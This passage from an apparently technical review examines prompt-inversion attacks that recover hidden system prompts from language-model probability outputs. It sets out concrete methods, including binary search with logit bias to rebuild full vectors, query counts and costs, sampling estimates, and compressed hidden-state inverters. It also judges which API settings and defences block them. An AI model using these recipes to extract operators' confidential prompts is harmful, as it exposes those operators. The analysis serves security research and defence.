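In an appendix to the prompt-inversion paper, Morris and colleagues describe a first attempt to apply the loop to language models. The corrector takes as input the probability vector of the hidden prompt, a guessed prompt, and the probability vector that the target model computes from the guess. They sampled the training guesses from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of the plain inverter and trained the corrector to output the true prompt. The target was the Llama 2 base model, and they again trained for 100 passes with the same settings.

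On prompts like those in its training data, the corrector had a BLEU of 58.7 after one step, about the same as the plain inverter's 59.2, and 56.4 after five steps. The plain inverter's standard error was about 2, so neither difference is large enough to show that correction does harm. But the test was easily sensitive enough to detect a gain like the 19 points that a single correction added in the embedding experiment.

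Judging by its one-step score, the corrector may have learned to ignore the guess. It receives the true vector, which is the plain inverter's only input, so it can reach about 59 from that alone. If most guesses in training are poor, ignoring them is a reasonable strategy, and repeating the step then adds nothing. A quick test would be to replace each guess and its vector with those of an unrelated prompt. If the score stayed near 58.7, the corrector was not using the guess.

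### Three possible causes

Morris and colleagues offer three explanations and test none of them. One is the quality of the training guesses. Most of the 100,000 guesses they plot have BLEU scores below 20, so the corrector was trained on few near-misses, such as a prompt that is correct except for one wrong name. From the second step onward, however, it corrected its own output, which averages almost 59 BLEU.

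The embedding experiment had a better spread of guesses, but the difference is smaller than the training guesses' average cosine similarity of 0.924 with the target suggests. On test passages, the same first-guess model had a BLEU of only 31.9. That corrector also trained mostly on texts with many errors, yet it could still fix single commas. Poor training guesses may therefore be only part of the cause.

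They also suggest "a lack of convexity" in the space of probabilities. A convex function has a single valley, so every step downhill leads towards the lowest point. Prompts are discrete, so the term applies only loosely, but the idea is plausible. Developers train embedding models to give similar texts similar vectors, and in the 2023 experiments on embeddings, guesses with a higher cosine similarity also tended to have a higher BLEU score. A language model, however, learns only to predict the next token. Changing the last word of a prompt may change the whole vector, while changing a name in the middle may barely move it. A guess could therefore get closer to the true prompt while its vector moved further from the true prompt's vector.

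*GPT, But Backwards* presents a search algorithm, SODA, that adjusts a candidate prompt step by step to bring the target model's output closer to the observed one. It uses the model's weights to calculate each adjustment. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens from the logits at one position. The search often gets stuck at candidates that no small adjustment improves, so SODA periodically clears the optimiser's memory of earlier steps. Without these resets, the recovery rate fell to 44.2%.

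Distance between outputs can therefore guide a search for short prompts, at least with access to the weights, but the search can get stuck at many points. The success rate also falls steeply with prompt length. On the smallest model tested, it fell from 98.5% for five tokens to 13.6% for ten. Prompts in the correction experiment could have up to 64 tokens.

The remaining explanation is that the architecture or the training settings were wrong. The inputs listed for the prompt corrector do not include the difference between the two vectors, which vec2text's corrector does receive. The network could compute this difference from its other inputs, but it would have to learn to do so for all 32,000 tokens. The appendix also does not mention beam search, which more than doubled the exact-match rate for embeddings.

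### Separating the explanations

An experiment could change only the guesses that the corrector trains on. Researchers could replace one, two, four or more words in true prompts, so that every level of BLEU up to 100 is equally common. These artificial errors may differ from an inverter's real ones, so researchers could also train two inverters on separate halves of the prompts and have each guess the other half. If the corrector then improved guesses that start at a BLEU of 60, the shortage of nearly correct training guesses was the cause.

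Researchers could measure the shape of the space without training a corrector. They would run the same altered prompts through the target model and count how often the version with fewer changes also has the closer log-probability vector. Repeating this with an embedding model on the same prompts would provide a baseline. A much lower count for the language model would support the second explanation. If the counts were similar and the better guesses did not help, the corrector's design would be the most likely cause, and the obvious next change would be to add the difference vector.

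Such a test should compare log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because KL divergence largely ignores the unlikely tokens.

No published result settles the question. The later gains by Nazir and colleagues came from reading more generation steps rather than from correcting guesses.

### Checking a guess without correcting it

Even if the correction loop never works for probabilities, its comparison step can be used on its own to check a candidate prompt. Running the candidate through the target model gives a vector to compare with the observed one. The candidate is wrong if the two clearly differ and almost certainly right if they match across the vocabulary, because different prompts very rarely give the same vector. SODA accepts a candidate when the difference is zero up to numerical error. With access to logits, it produced no false positives, even when it searched for prompts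 of the wrong length.

A mismatch does not show which token is wrong. If a 20-token guess has one error, trying every other token at every position takes about 640,000 runs of the target model. With two errors, there are about 195 billion combinations. The search is only practical if something proposes a short list of likely replacements, as the corrector does in vec2text.

Recovery from hidden states avoids this problem because it can check one position at a time. Słowikowski and Majewski, for example, accept the first candidate token whose error falls below a threshold, so a failed check points to a particular token.

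Checking a candidate doesn't require the target model's weights, but the same version of the model must be run with the candidate in the hidden prompt's place. Any surrounding text must be identical, including the user's message and the markers that separate it from the prompt. This is possible when a company builds its product on a model that anyone can use with their own instructions, but not when the company has fine-tuned a private version and lets users send only messages.

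The precision needed depends on how repeatable the outputs are. If the model always computes exactly the same numbers for the same prompt, the true prompt will match even when the values are heavily rounded, and a single different entry rules out a candidate. In practice, different hardware or a different batch of requests can change the results slightly. If each log-probability may be off by up to ε, two readings for the same prompt can differ by up to 2ε, so only a larger gap counts as evidence against a candidate. With ε = 0.03, a token's probability could change by about 6% without ruling anything out. Changing one unimportant word in the prompt may shift most tokens' probabilities by less than this, though comparing thousands of tokens can still reveal a consistent difference.

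Loss of precision can hurt a corrector badly. When Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits, Vec2text's BLEU score on one collection of passages fell from 59.1 to 19.0, although the embeddings worked as well as before for search. The corrector was trained on unrounded embeddings, so retraining might recover some of the loss. A prompt corrector might be more sensitive to rounding than the plain prompt inverter, because the differences it has to detect shrink as its guess improves.

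Output text is much weaker evidence than probabilities for checking a guessed prompt. *Was it Slander?* (2024) distinguishes exact inversion, which recovers the original input, from the easier task of finding any input that makes the observed output at least as likely as the original did. An input that meets only the easier goal can still pass a text-based check. SODA's exact-match rate fell from 79.5% to 3.6% when it had 25 tokens of output text instead of one position's logits.

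The plain inverter recovers about a quarter of familiar prompts exactly, but its wrong answers are just as fluent as its right ones. An auditor could identify the exact recoveries by running each answer through the target model and checking the probabilities, which would take one extra run per prompt. The same check could rank several candidates from the inverter, although ranking only helps if a better prompt is already on the list.

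### Rewording the reply

Ye and colleagues use a check of this kind to refine prompts recovered from text. Their idea is that a reply may happen to be worded in a way that misleads the inverter. They ask the target model to rewrite the reply with the same meaning, recover a prompt from each new version, and calculate how likely each recovered prompt makes the original reply. They keep the prompt with the highest likelihood:

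y* = argmax P(y | g(ỹ)), over all rewritten versions ỹ

where y is the original reply, g is the inverter, and g(y*) is the prompt they keep. Each round adds three new versions, and the best ones serve as starting points for the next round. To save time, the search runs only when the likelihood for the first recovered prompt is below 0.5, which happens for about 15% of prompts.

| Rounds of search | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match (%) |
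|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.20 | 59.95 | 6.65 |
| 1 | 35.97 | 60.77 | 7.05 |
| 2 | 36.06 | 60.90 | 7.05 |

The gain is small, and almost all of it comes from the first round. The exact-match figures are consistent with a test set of 2,000 prompts, which would mean the search produced a net gain of eight exact matches. Without standard errors, it is hard to rule out chance. But only about 300 of those prompts would have gone through the search, so a gain of 0.77 BLEU across the whole test set averages about 5 points per searched prompt.

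The method requires scoring a given reply under any chosen prompt, and Ye and colleagues assume full access to the model's weights. It also has no direct equivalent for a probability vector, because a vector cannot be reworded. The closest substitute would be to sample several prompts from the inverter and keep the one whose next-token probabilities are nearest to the observed ones.

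## Getting the full vector when a service withholds it

The single-step inverter takes as input the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services return a few at most. An attacker can work with just those few, which greatly reduces accuracy, or use the service's other options to work out the missing probabilities.

### How much of the vector the inverter needs

Morris and colleagues trained a series of inverters that each received only the k highest probabilities, with all other entries set to the minimum. They used the small setup from the ablations.

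| Entries kept (k) | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 ± 0.5 | 4.6 ± 0.2 |
| 10 | 17.3 ± 0.5 | 4.6 ± 0.2 |
| 100 | 21.5 ± 0.9 | 8.0 ± 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 39.2 ± 1.3 | 21.4 ± 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 30.7 ± 1.4 |
| 32,000 | 60.1 ± 1.3 | 38.5 ± 1.5 |

The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter given only their probabilities loses 44% of its BLEU score. Expanding its input from the top 10,000 entries to the full vector adds almost eight BLEU points, although the added entries together hold less than 2% of the probability.

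The rows for k = 1 and k = 10 are identical, including the standard errors. Ten probabilities should reveal a little more than one, so both inverters probably learned to ignore their input and write the same typical prompt every time. If so, 4.6 is the score an inverter gets on this test set without using its input, and it doesn't prove that ten probabilities are useless. A design that received the names of the ten tokens as text might do better. The improvement might be small, though, because GPT-4 had the names of the top 100 tokens in the few-shot test and its BLEU stayed below 7 on every set of prompts.

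The table's target model is unclear. The caption gives 32,000 as the vocabulary size of Llama 2, but the last row matches the GPT-2 baseline from the ablations in both scores and both standard errors. Two different targets would hardly agree on all four numbers, so this row is almost certainly the GPT-2 baseline. Most likely the whole table is for GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, and the label 32,000 is wrong. The other rows may instead be for Llama 2, with the baseline added for comparison, in which case the 44% loss compares two different targets. The rise from 8.0 at k = 100 to 30.7 at k = 10,000 doesn't depend on the last row and is enough to show that an inverter needs thousands of entries.

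### Likely and unlikely tokens

In another experiment, Morris and colleagues gave an inverter trained on full vectors only k of the probabilities and replaced the rest with the mean value. They kept the k most likely tokens, the k least likely, or k at random, with k from 1 to 32,000. The most likely tokens were the most useful, and the least likely were only slightly more useful than a random selection. In all three cases, recovery was poor until they kept almost the whole vector.

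Morris and colleagues conclude from this that the inverter focuses on the likelier words, while elsewhere in the paper they stress how much information the unlikely ones hold. The scores from the first experiment show how both can be true. Measured from the floor of 4.6, the top 1,000 tokens add 16.8 BLEU points and the other 31,000 add 17.1. A token in the top 1,000 is therefore worth about 30 times as much as one outside it, but there are 31 times as many outside. (This takes the table's vocabulary size at face value and counts the likely tokens first, so any information that both groups share goes to the likely ones.)

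The second experiment also exaggerates how much information the inverter needs. That inverter was not trained on vectors with thousands of identical entries, so some of its errors must come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. The inverters in the first experiment were trained on their reduced vectors, so their scores are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve with the top k tokens.

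### Rebuilding the vector from the winning token

Some programming interfaces offer logit bias, which adds a chosen number to one token's logit before the model picks the next token. They may also let the user set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. With these two options, Morris and colleagues can reconstruct the whole vector without seeing any probabilities.

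Suppose the likeliest token has logit z* and some other token has logit zᵢ. With a bias of b, the other token wins as soon as zᵢ + b exceeds z*. The smallest bias that makes it win is therefore

bᵢ = z* − zᵢ = log p* − log pᵢ

which is exactly the gap between the two log-probabilities. To find it, the attacker doubles the bias until the token wins, then narrows the range by binary search, testing the midpoint each time. The table follows the search for a token whose true gap is 5.3.

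| Bias | Does the token win? | What the attacker now knows about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | more than 1 |
| 2 | no | more than 2 |
| 4 | no | more than 4 |
| 8 | yes | between 4 and 8 |
| 6 | yes | between 4 and 6 |
| 5 | no | between 5 and 6 |
| 5.5 | yes | between 5 and 5.5 |
| 5.25 | no | between 5.25 and 5.5 |
| 5.375 | yes | between 5.25 and 5.375 |

After nine queries, the midpoint of the remaining range is 5.31, close to the true value. The published algorithm resets the lower limit to zero after the doubling stage, so it would test a bias of 4 twice. Keeping the last losing bias as the lower limit saves one query per token.

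Once the attacker has the gap for every token, softmax turns the gaps into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(−bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−bⱼ)

For the three-token vocabulary in the first section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gaps from the largest logit are 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of the negated gaps are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to 1.503. Dividing each by this sum gives the original probabilities, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logits remain unknown, but the inverter works better with log-probabilities anyway.

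If the service also returns the log-probability of the likeliest token, the attacker doesn't need to search the whole vocabulary before getting usable numbers. Nazir and colleagues describe this version for OpenAI's interface. One search gives the gap for one token, and subtracting the gap from log p* gives that token's log-probability. (Their paper has a plus sign where the bias should be subtracted.)

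### Counting the queries

The total number of queries is the vocabulary size times the queries per token. If the attacker skips the doubling stage and starts with a range of 0 to 32, nine halvings leave a range 0.0625 wide. The midpoint is then off by at most about 0.03, which is close to the rounding error of bfloat16 for most unlikely tokens. This takes 288,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 1.15 million for Llama 3's 128,256. The searches are independent, so they can all run at the same time.

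These queries recover one vector, for one hidden prompt followed by one user message, but they can be cheap. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, 288,000 requests with 100 input tokens and one output token each would cost about $3. At GPT-6 Sol's launch prices, they would cost about $60. These figures only compare prices, since OpenAI's models have larger vocabularies and may not accept logit bias. A provider could also notice hundreds of thousands of nearly identical requests, or block them with a rate limit.

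### Using returned probabilities

When the service returns log-probabilities for the two likeliest tokens, one query per token is enough. The attacker first notes the likeliest token and its log-probability, log p*. Then they give another token a bias b large enough to put it in first place, which moves the old winner to second. The response now contains both tokens' log-probabilities under the bias, log p′ᵢ and log p′*. Adding a bias changes the gap between the two tokens by exactly b, so

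log pᵢ = log p* + (log p′ᵢ − log p′*) − b

In the three-token example, adding a bias of 3 to the least likely token raises its probability to 0.665 and lowers that of the originally most likely token to 0.245. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is 1. Subtracting the bias of 3 and adding the originally most likely token's unbiased log-probability of −0.41 gives −2.41, which is the logarithm of the least likely token's original probability, 0.090.

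Morris and colleagues reach an equivalent result in an appendix by first solving for Z, the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. They assume that the bias increases Z by exp(b), but the true increase is exp(zᵢ)(exp(b) − 1). The mistake cancels out of the final log-probability, but the derivation's value of Z is wrong and can't be relied on for anything else.

This method takes 32,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If a service returns the top 20 tokens with their probabilities and accepts several biases at once, the attacker could raise 19 tokens above the original top token in each query and recover the whole vector in about 1,700 queries.

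The shortcut works only if the returned log-probabilities include the effect of the bias. A provider can block it by calculating the log-probabilities before applying the bias. The binary search would still work, because it relies on which token the model picks.

### Repeated sampling

Without logit bias, an attacker can send the same request many times at a temperature of 1 and count how often each token appears first in the output. Morris and colleagues compared this approach with binary search on a simulated service, a local copy of Llama 2 that accepted one logit bias and returned only the most likely token. Binary search produced a useful vector with fewer queries.

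Sampling is very inefficient for unlikely tokens. If 31,000 tokens share 2% of the probability equally, each has a probability of about 0.00000065. In 288,000 samples, each would appear 0.19 times on average, so the attacker would never see about five out of six of these tokens. Estimating the probability of one of them to within 10% would take around 155 million samples. The binary search needs only nine queries per token because it doesn't have to wait for the token to be sampled.

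Sampling and logit bias also work together. Suppose a service accepts logit bias but always samples at a temperature of 1. If a token with probability p appears in a share q of the replies under a bias of b, then

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + b

The attacker raises the bias until the token appears about half the time, then counts its appearances. With 400 samples, the standard error of the log-probability is about 0.1. Random sampling therefore makes the attack require more queries but doesn't prevent it. The table compares these estimates for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

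| What the service allows | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| Logit bias on many tokens, top 20 log-probabilities | 1,700 |
| Logit bias on one token, top 2 log-probabilities | 32,000 |
| Logit bias, text only, temperature 0 | 288,000 |
| Logit bias, text only, temperature 1 | 13 million |
| No logit bias, text only, temperature 1 | 155 million |
| No logit bias, text only, temperature 0 | impossible |

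The 155 million samples cover all tokens at once, but they give 10% accuracy for tokens of average probability within the tail, and rarer tokens need more samples. An attacker may not need that accuracy for every token, since the inverter already recovers some of the prompt from the top 1,000.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p as protection

Providers could also change how the model samples. Morris and colleagues tested temperature, top-k and top-p on the Llama 2 base model. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The researchers altered the probabilities as each setting would and gave the result to their trained inverter.

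The inverter performed best at a temperature of 1 and worse at higher or lower temperatures. With top-k and top-p, it performed well only when almost the whole distribution was kept. Each setting protected the prompt more the further it moved the model from its normal behaviour, so a provider using these settings to keep prompts secret would get less natural or less varied text.

Changing the temperature protects the prompt less than the temperature result suggests. Setting the temperature to τ divides every log-probability by τ and shifts them all by the same constant. An attacker who knows τ can recover the original vector by multiplying the log-probabilities by τ and applying softmax again. In the three-token example, a temperature of 1.5 shrinks the gaps from 1 and 2 to 0.67 and 1.33, and multiplying by 1.5 restores them. The inverter failed because it was trained on vectors at a temperature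 of 1 and its input wasn't converted back to that temperature. Rounding could erase the small differences at very high temperatures, but little is lost at moderate ones.

Top-k and top-p delete information by setting the probability of every excluded token to zero. A top-p of 0.98 leaves very roughly 1,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary, and an inverter trained on 1,000 entries still had a BLEU of 21.4 in the small-scale experiment. Neither setting stops an attacker who can use logit bias, because the bias applies before sampling and a large enough one brings any excluded token back into the permitted group.

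### The advice to set the temperature to 0

Returning no probabilities and setting the temperature to 0 does not protect a prompt if users can still set logit bias. Morris and colleagues call this defence the "only foolproof way" to protect a prompt while letting users generate text, but their own algorithm defeats it using only logit bias and text generated at temperature 0. That claim is in their conclusion. In their section on defences, they warn that an attacker could "trivially reconstruct" the probabilities from deterministic output, and they suggest random sampling instead.

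The two recommendations suit different services. If users can set logit bias, sampling is safer than a temperature of 0, because the noise in the answers makes the attack about 45 times as expensive by the estimates above. If users can't set logit bias, a temperature of 0 is safer, because repeating a query returns the same token and reveals nothing new, while repeated sampling slowly reveals the distribution. The advice should therefore include removing logit bias, which matters more than the choice of temperature.

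Even then, only the vector is safe, and no setting that still returns useful text is foolproof. A user can follow the hidden prompt with many different messages, and each reply may reveal another part of it. At a temperature of 0, text-only inverters such as output2prompt would no longer get 64 different replies to the same message, but the attacker could vary the message instead. The target model might also repeat its instructions when asked.

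### What services offer in late 2026

The newest commercial models offer fewer of the options these attacks need. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, lists options to return up to 20 log-probabilities per position, add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's logit, and set the temperature between 0 and 2. That bias range is ample, since adding 100 is enough to make a token the most likely even if it was 10⁴³ times less likely than the top one. But according to the same page, support for these options varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer.

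GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities or a custom temperature. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both options unless they turn reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide doesn't mention logit bias, so it is uncertain whether the binary search would work on any of these models. OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention log-probabilities.

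According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its service ignores log-probability and logit-bias settings in requests written in OpenAI's format. It also rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models. An attacker limited to this interface could only sample repeatedly, which is the least efficient method in the table above. The temperature restriction is the opposite of what Morris and colleagues recommend for protecting the vector.

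| Models | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | not stated | not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | not stated | adjustable only with reasoning off |
| OpenAI models that support every option | up to 20 | −100 to 100 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude 4.7 and later, OpenAI format | none | ignored | only 1 |

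The third row probably includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models. In October 2026, OpenAI still listed the main versions of both without a shutdown date, while GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo were due to shut down that month. Microsoft documents the same logit bias range and a log-probability option in its own service for OpenAI models. Outside the largest developers, Weights & Biases lists logit bias and log-probabilities as options in its inference service.

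There is less evidence about Google's Gemini. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash in OpenAI's format, and a reply confirmed that this format did not yet support them. Google's own format may provide them, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues had 20 log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 when they worked out the model's number format.

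A model's behaviour can also differ from its documentation, so it helps to test the exact model before relying on its log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. One found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token. But asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.1 returned up to five. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still had errors with its smaller version.

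A developer's sample code in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that gpt-5-chat-latest, a retired model that OpenAI scheduled to close in July 2026, accepted logit bias at a temperature of 0 but rejected requests for log-probabilities. Anyone who could use those two settings could still have recovered the probabilities by binary search.

However, these options are for developers, who normally write the prompt themselves. Someone using a finished product, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, can usually send only messages, while the company's software chooses the settings. The attack can work only if the user can set logit bias while someone else's instructions remain in place. That could happen if a company forwards its users' settings to the provider, or if a provider adds its own hidden text to developers' requests. The attack is therefore possible in far fewer cases than the number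 of services with logit bias suggests.

### Where the full vector is available anyway

People who run a model with public weights on their own hardware can read every probability directly. The software has to compute the full vector to choose a token, so saving it takes only storage. Morris and colleagues obtained all their main results on Llama 2 this way. Whoever runs the model normally knows the prompt too, but they might share the probabilities without it. An operator might give an auditor the model's raw outputs while keeping the instructions secret, or a research group might publish saved probability vectors after deleting private prompts. In both cases, the inverter gets its ideal input without any queries.

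Open weights help an attacker even when the hidden prompt is on someone else's server. If a company builds its product on a public model without changing the weights, the attacker can create all the training pairs on a private copy and then needs to extract only one vector from the company's service.

With a closed model, the attacker also has to collect the training pairs through the service. At 288,000 queries per vector, the 2.33 million prompts in Instructions-2M would take about 670 billion queries, or around $7 million at the GPT-6 Luna prices used above. Training on a related open model would avoid this cost, but the inverters lost more than 20 points of token F1 on familiar prompts just from moving to a larger Llama 2. Preparing an inverter for a closed model is therefore far more expensive than using it, unless the attacker can manage with fewer entries per vector. Nazir and colleagues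 estimate that their compressed representation would need about 4,600 log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of all 100,277.

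## Reading several generation steps through a compressed representation

A language model computes all its next-token probabilities from one hidden state, which has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. A few thousand well-chosen log-probabilities therefore determine all the others. Nazir and colleagues use this to shrink each log-probability vector, so their inverter can read vectors from up to 64 generation steps instead of one. *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (2025), their plain-language account, describes input size as the main obstacle for earlier inverters. Clues about a prompt may appear only many tokens into the reply, but 16 full vectors from Llama 2 contain 512,000 numbers.

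### From log-probabilities back to the hidden state

Let h be the hidden state, a list of D numbers, and let W be the model's output matrix, which has one row wᵢ of D weights for every token. The logit of token i is wᵢ · h, so its log-probability is

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Z is the same for every token, and subtracting the log-probability of a fixed reference token r removes it:

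log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

The right-hand side is a linear function of h. Taking this difference for D tokens gives D linear equations for the D unknown numbers in h. If the equations are independent, they determine h, and h determines the probability of every other token.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and the hidden state h = (1, 2), with token 4 as the reference.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Minus token 4's |
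|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 | 0 |

The first two numbers in the last column are the hidden state. The third is their sum, so it adds no information. Someone who knew only W and the log-probabilities of tokens 1, 2 and 4 could calculate that token 3 has a log-probability of −3.44 + 3 = −0.44.

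A real model's rows are less convenient, so the D differences equal the hidden state multiplied by some D × D matrix. This matrix is the same for every prompt, so an inverter can learn to use the transformed numbers directly, without being given the matrix.

### Which tokens to keep

The compression loses nothing only if the D rows wᵢ − wᵣ are linearly independent, so that their matrix has full rank. If token 3 had the row (2, 0) instead of (1, 1), for example, keeping tokens 1 and 3 would give the first coordinate of h and its double, but no information about the second coordinate.

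Rows that are almost dependent are also a problem, because they amplify rounding errors in the log-probabilities. With the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the second coordinate contributes only a hundredth of its value to the output, so a rounding error of 0.03 in one log-probability would move the estimate of that coordinate by 3.

Nazir and colleagues found that their inverter did better with D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of the first D have nearly dependent rows. Llama 2's vocabulary begins with a few special markers and 256 tokens for single bytes. Many of these rarely occur in ordinary text, so training may have left their rows close together. A random sample would probably include fewer of them, and for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the 100 spare tokens add only 2.4% to the size of the representation.

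The low dimension of the outputs was already known. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved that a model's logits and probabilities lie in a D-dimensional space. They also showed that after collecting D complete vectors from a service, an attacker can work out each further vector from about D of its entries. All three later worked on the multi-step inverter. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) independently used the same property to measure the hidden size of commercial models. For under $20, they recovered the entire output matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation.

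### What went wrong with the 2023 projection

Such a small code is a reason to re-examine the single projection that scored a BLEU of 4.1 in the 2023 ablations. Morris and colleagues concluded that compressing the whole vector into one embedding discards significant information. However, Carlini and colleagues found that the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, the target in that test, effectively use only 757 of their 768 dimensions. With one more dimension for the shared term log Z, a linear code of 758 numbers can hold all the information in a vector of 50,257.

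The projection may still have been too narrow, because T5-small, the inverter in the ablations, has 512-dimensional embeddings, and a linear map into one of them must drop about a third of the dimensions. But that should cause only a partial loss, and 4.1 is no better than an inverter that ignores its input would score. A linear map can also drop many dimensions and still keep different prompts distinguishable. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) notes that the number of linear dimensions can overstate how much the hidden states vary, because a narrow nonlinear layer inside the model can confine them to a curved surface of lower dimension.

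The one-step version of Nazir and colleagues' inverter is better evidence against width as the main cause. It compresses 4,196 numbers into a single 768-dimensional embedding, a larger reduction than from 757 to 512, and still performs about as well as the block design. But its compression is nonlinear, because Nazir and colleagues expected a linear map to lose information.

The form of the input is a more likely cause. Morris and colleagues mention that the vector has passed through a softmax when they explain why a projection would lose information. If the projection received plain probabilities, it would have had little information beyond the few most likely tokens.

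Training could also have failed with log-probabilities as input. The ablation used a million examples and 40 passes, which was enough for the block design to reach a BLEU of 38.5, so the amount of training alone can't explain the result. But a projection that mixes 50,257 inputs at once may have been harder to train than 99 small networks with 512 inputs each. One test that takes little compute would be to repeat the ablation with 868 log-probabilities, each minus the reference token's, and the same 512-number embedding. A BLEU near 38.5 would rule out the embedding's width as the cause. Running the full log-probability vector through the same projection would then separate the effect of the input from that of the training.

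### The inverter

Nazir and colleagues call their method PILS, for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences". The target model generates a reply to each training prompt by greedy decoding. At every step, the researchers record the log-probabilities of the same random tokens and subtract the reference token's log-probability from each. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 4,196 numbers per step.

A small network called an adapter turns each of these vectors into the 768 numbers that T5-base expects for one word. It has one hidden layer of D units with a GELU activation and uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. The encoder reads the resulting embeddings in order, one per generation step, and the decoder writes the prompt.

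The numbers mean the same thing at every step, so one adapter can process all the steps, whereas the single-step inverter needs a separate network for each block. Based on the stated sizes, the adapter has about 20 million weights. The encoder's input is also shorter, since 32 steps take up 32 positions, while a single uncompressed vector takes up 42.

The inverter does not receive the text of the reply, but it could infer most of it, because each hidden state determines which token is most likely and greedy decoding always picks that token.

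The prompts, the number of passes and the peak learning rate were the same as for the single-step inverter. With 250 examples per batch, one pass took about 9,200 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 3,200. Training took about a week on four NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards.

### What the compression saves

For each generation step, an attacker needs D + 1 log-probabilities, where D is the model's hidden size, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 4,600 instead of 100,277, so 21 compressed steps would still require fewer log-probabilities than one full vector. Finlayson and colleagues' own estimate of the hidden size, about 4,096, would reduce the number needed slightly further.

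The saving depends on the ratio of vocabulary size to hidden-state size. It is about 30-fold for Llama 3.1 8B but less than eightfold for Llama 2 7B. The multi-step inverter gets more from each log-probability, but its best results on Llama 2 use 64 steps, which take about 269,000 log-probabilities, or more than eight full vectors.

Nazir and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the chosen log-probabilities at every step, but logit bias alone may not allow this. A bias that makes a token the most likely at step 10 usually applies to steps 1 to 9 as well, and would change the reply before step 10. The attacker would need a service that continues a partly written reply, so that the step of interest is always the first one generated.

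### Accuracy on user prompts

With one step, exact match on the Llama 2 base model is 27.0% with the compressed vector and 26.6% with the full one, which supports the claim that the compression loses little. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the compressed input may even be easier to use because it is linear in the hidden state, while they describe the single-step inverter's input as nonlinear. The only nonlinear part of a log-probability is log Z, which is the same for every token, so any such advantage should be small.

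Using more generation steps improves recovery substantially. The table gives exact-match rates in per cent for Llama 2 Chat, with standard errors of at most 1.6 points for the multi-step inverter. The last row shows the best result from any earlier method.

| Steps in training | Steps in testing | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
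| 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Best earlier method | | 23.4 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

The multi-step inverter exactly recovers more of the unfamiliar coding prompts than of the familiar prompts, whereas the single-step inverter lost most of its exact matches when it moved to coding prompts. On Anthropic HH, the multi-step inverter doubles the previous best result but still misses seven out of eight prompts.

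Prompts are easier to recover from the base model in most cases. With 16 generation steps in training and 32 in testing, the inverter for the base model recovered 51.2% of familiar prompts, 48.1% of coding prompts and 35.4% of Anthropic HH prompts. On the two unfamiliar collections, coding and Anthropic HH, asking the base model to repeat its prompt still recovered more when the best handwritten request was used.

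Llama 3 Instruct is harder to invert, with rates of 32.6%, 21.6% and 5.1% for the same numbers of steps. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the model's more robust training for safety and instruction-following hides the prompt better. But they also trained this inverter for 50 passes instead of 100, which may explain some of the gap.

### Why longer replies help

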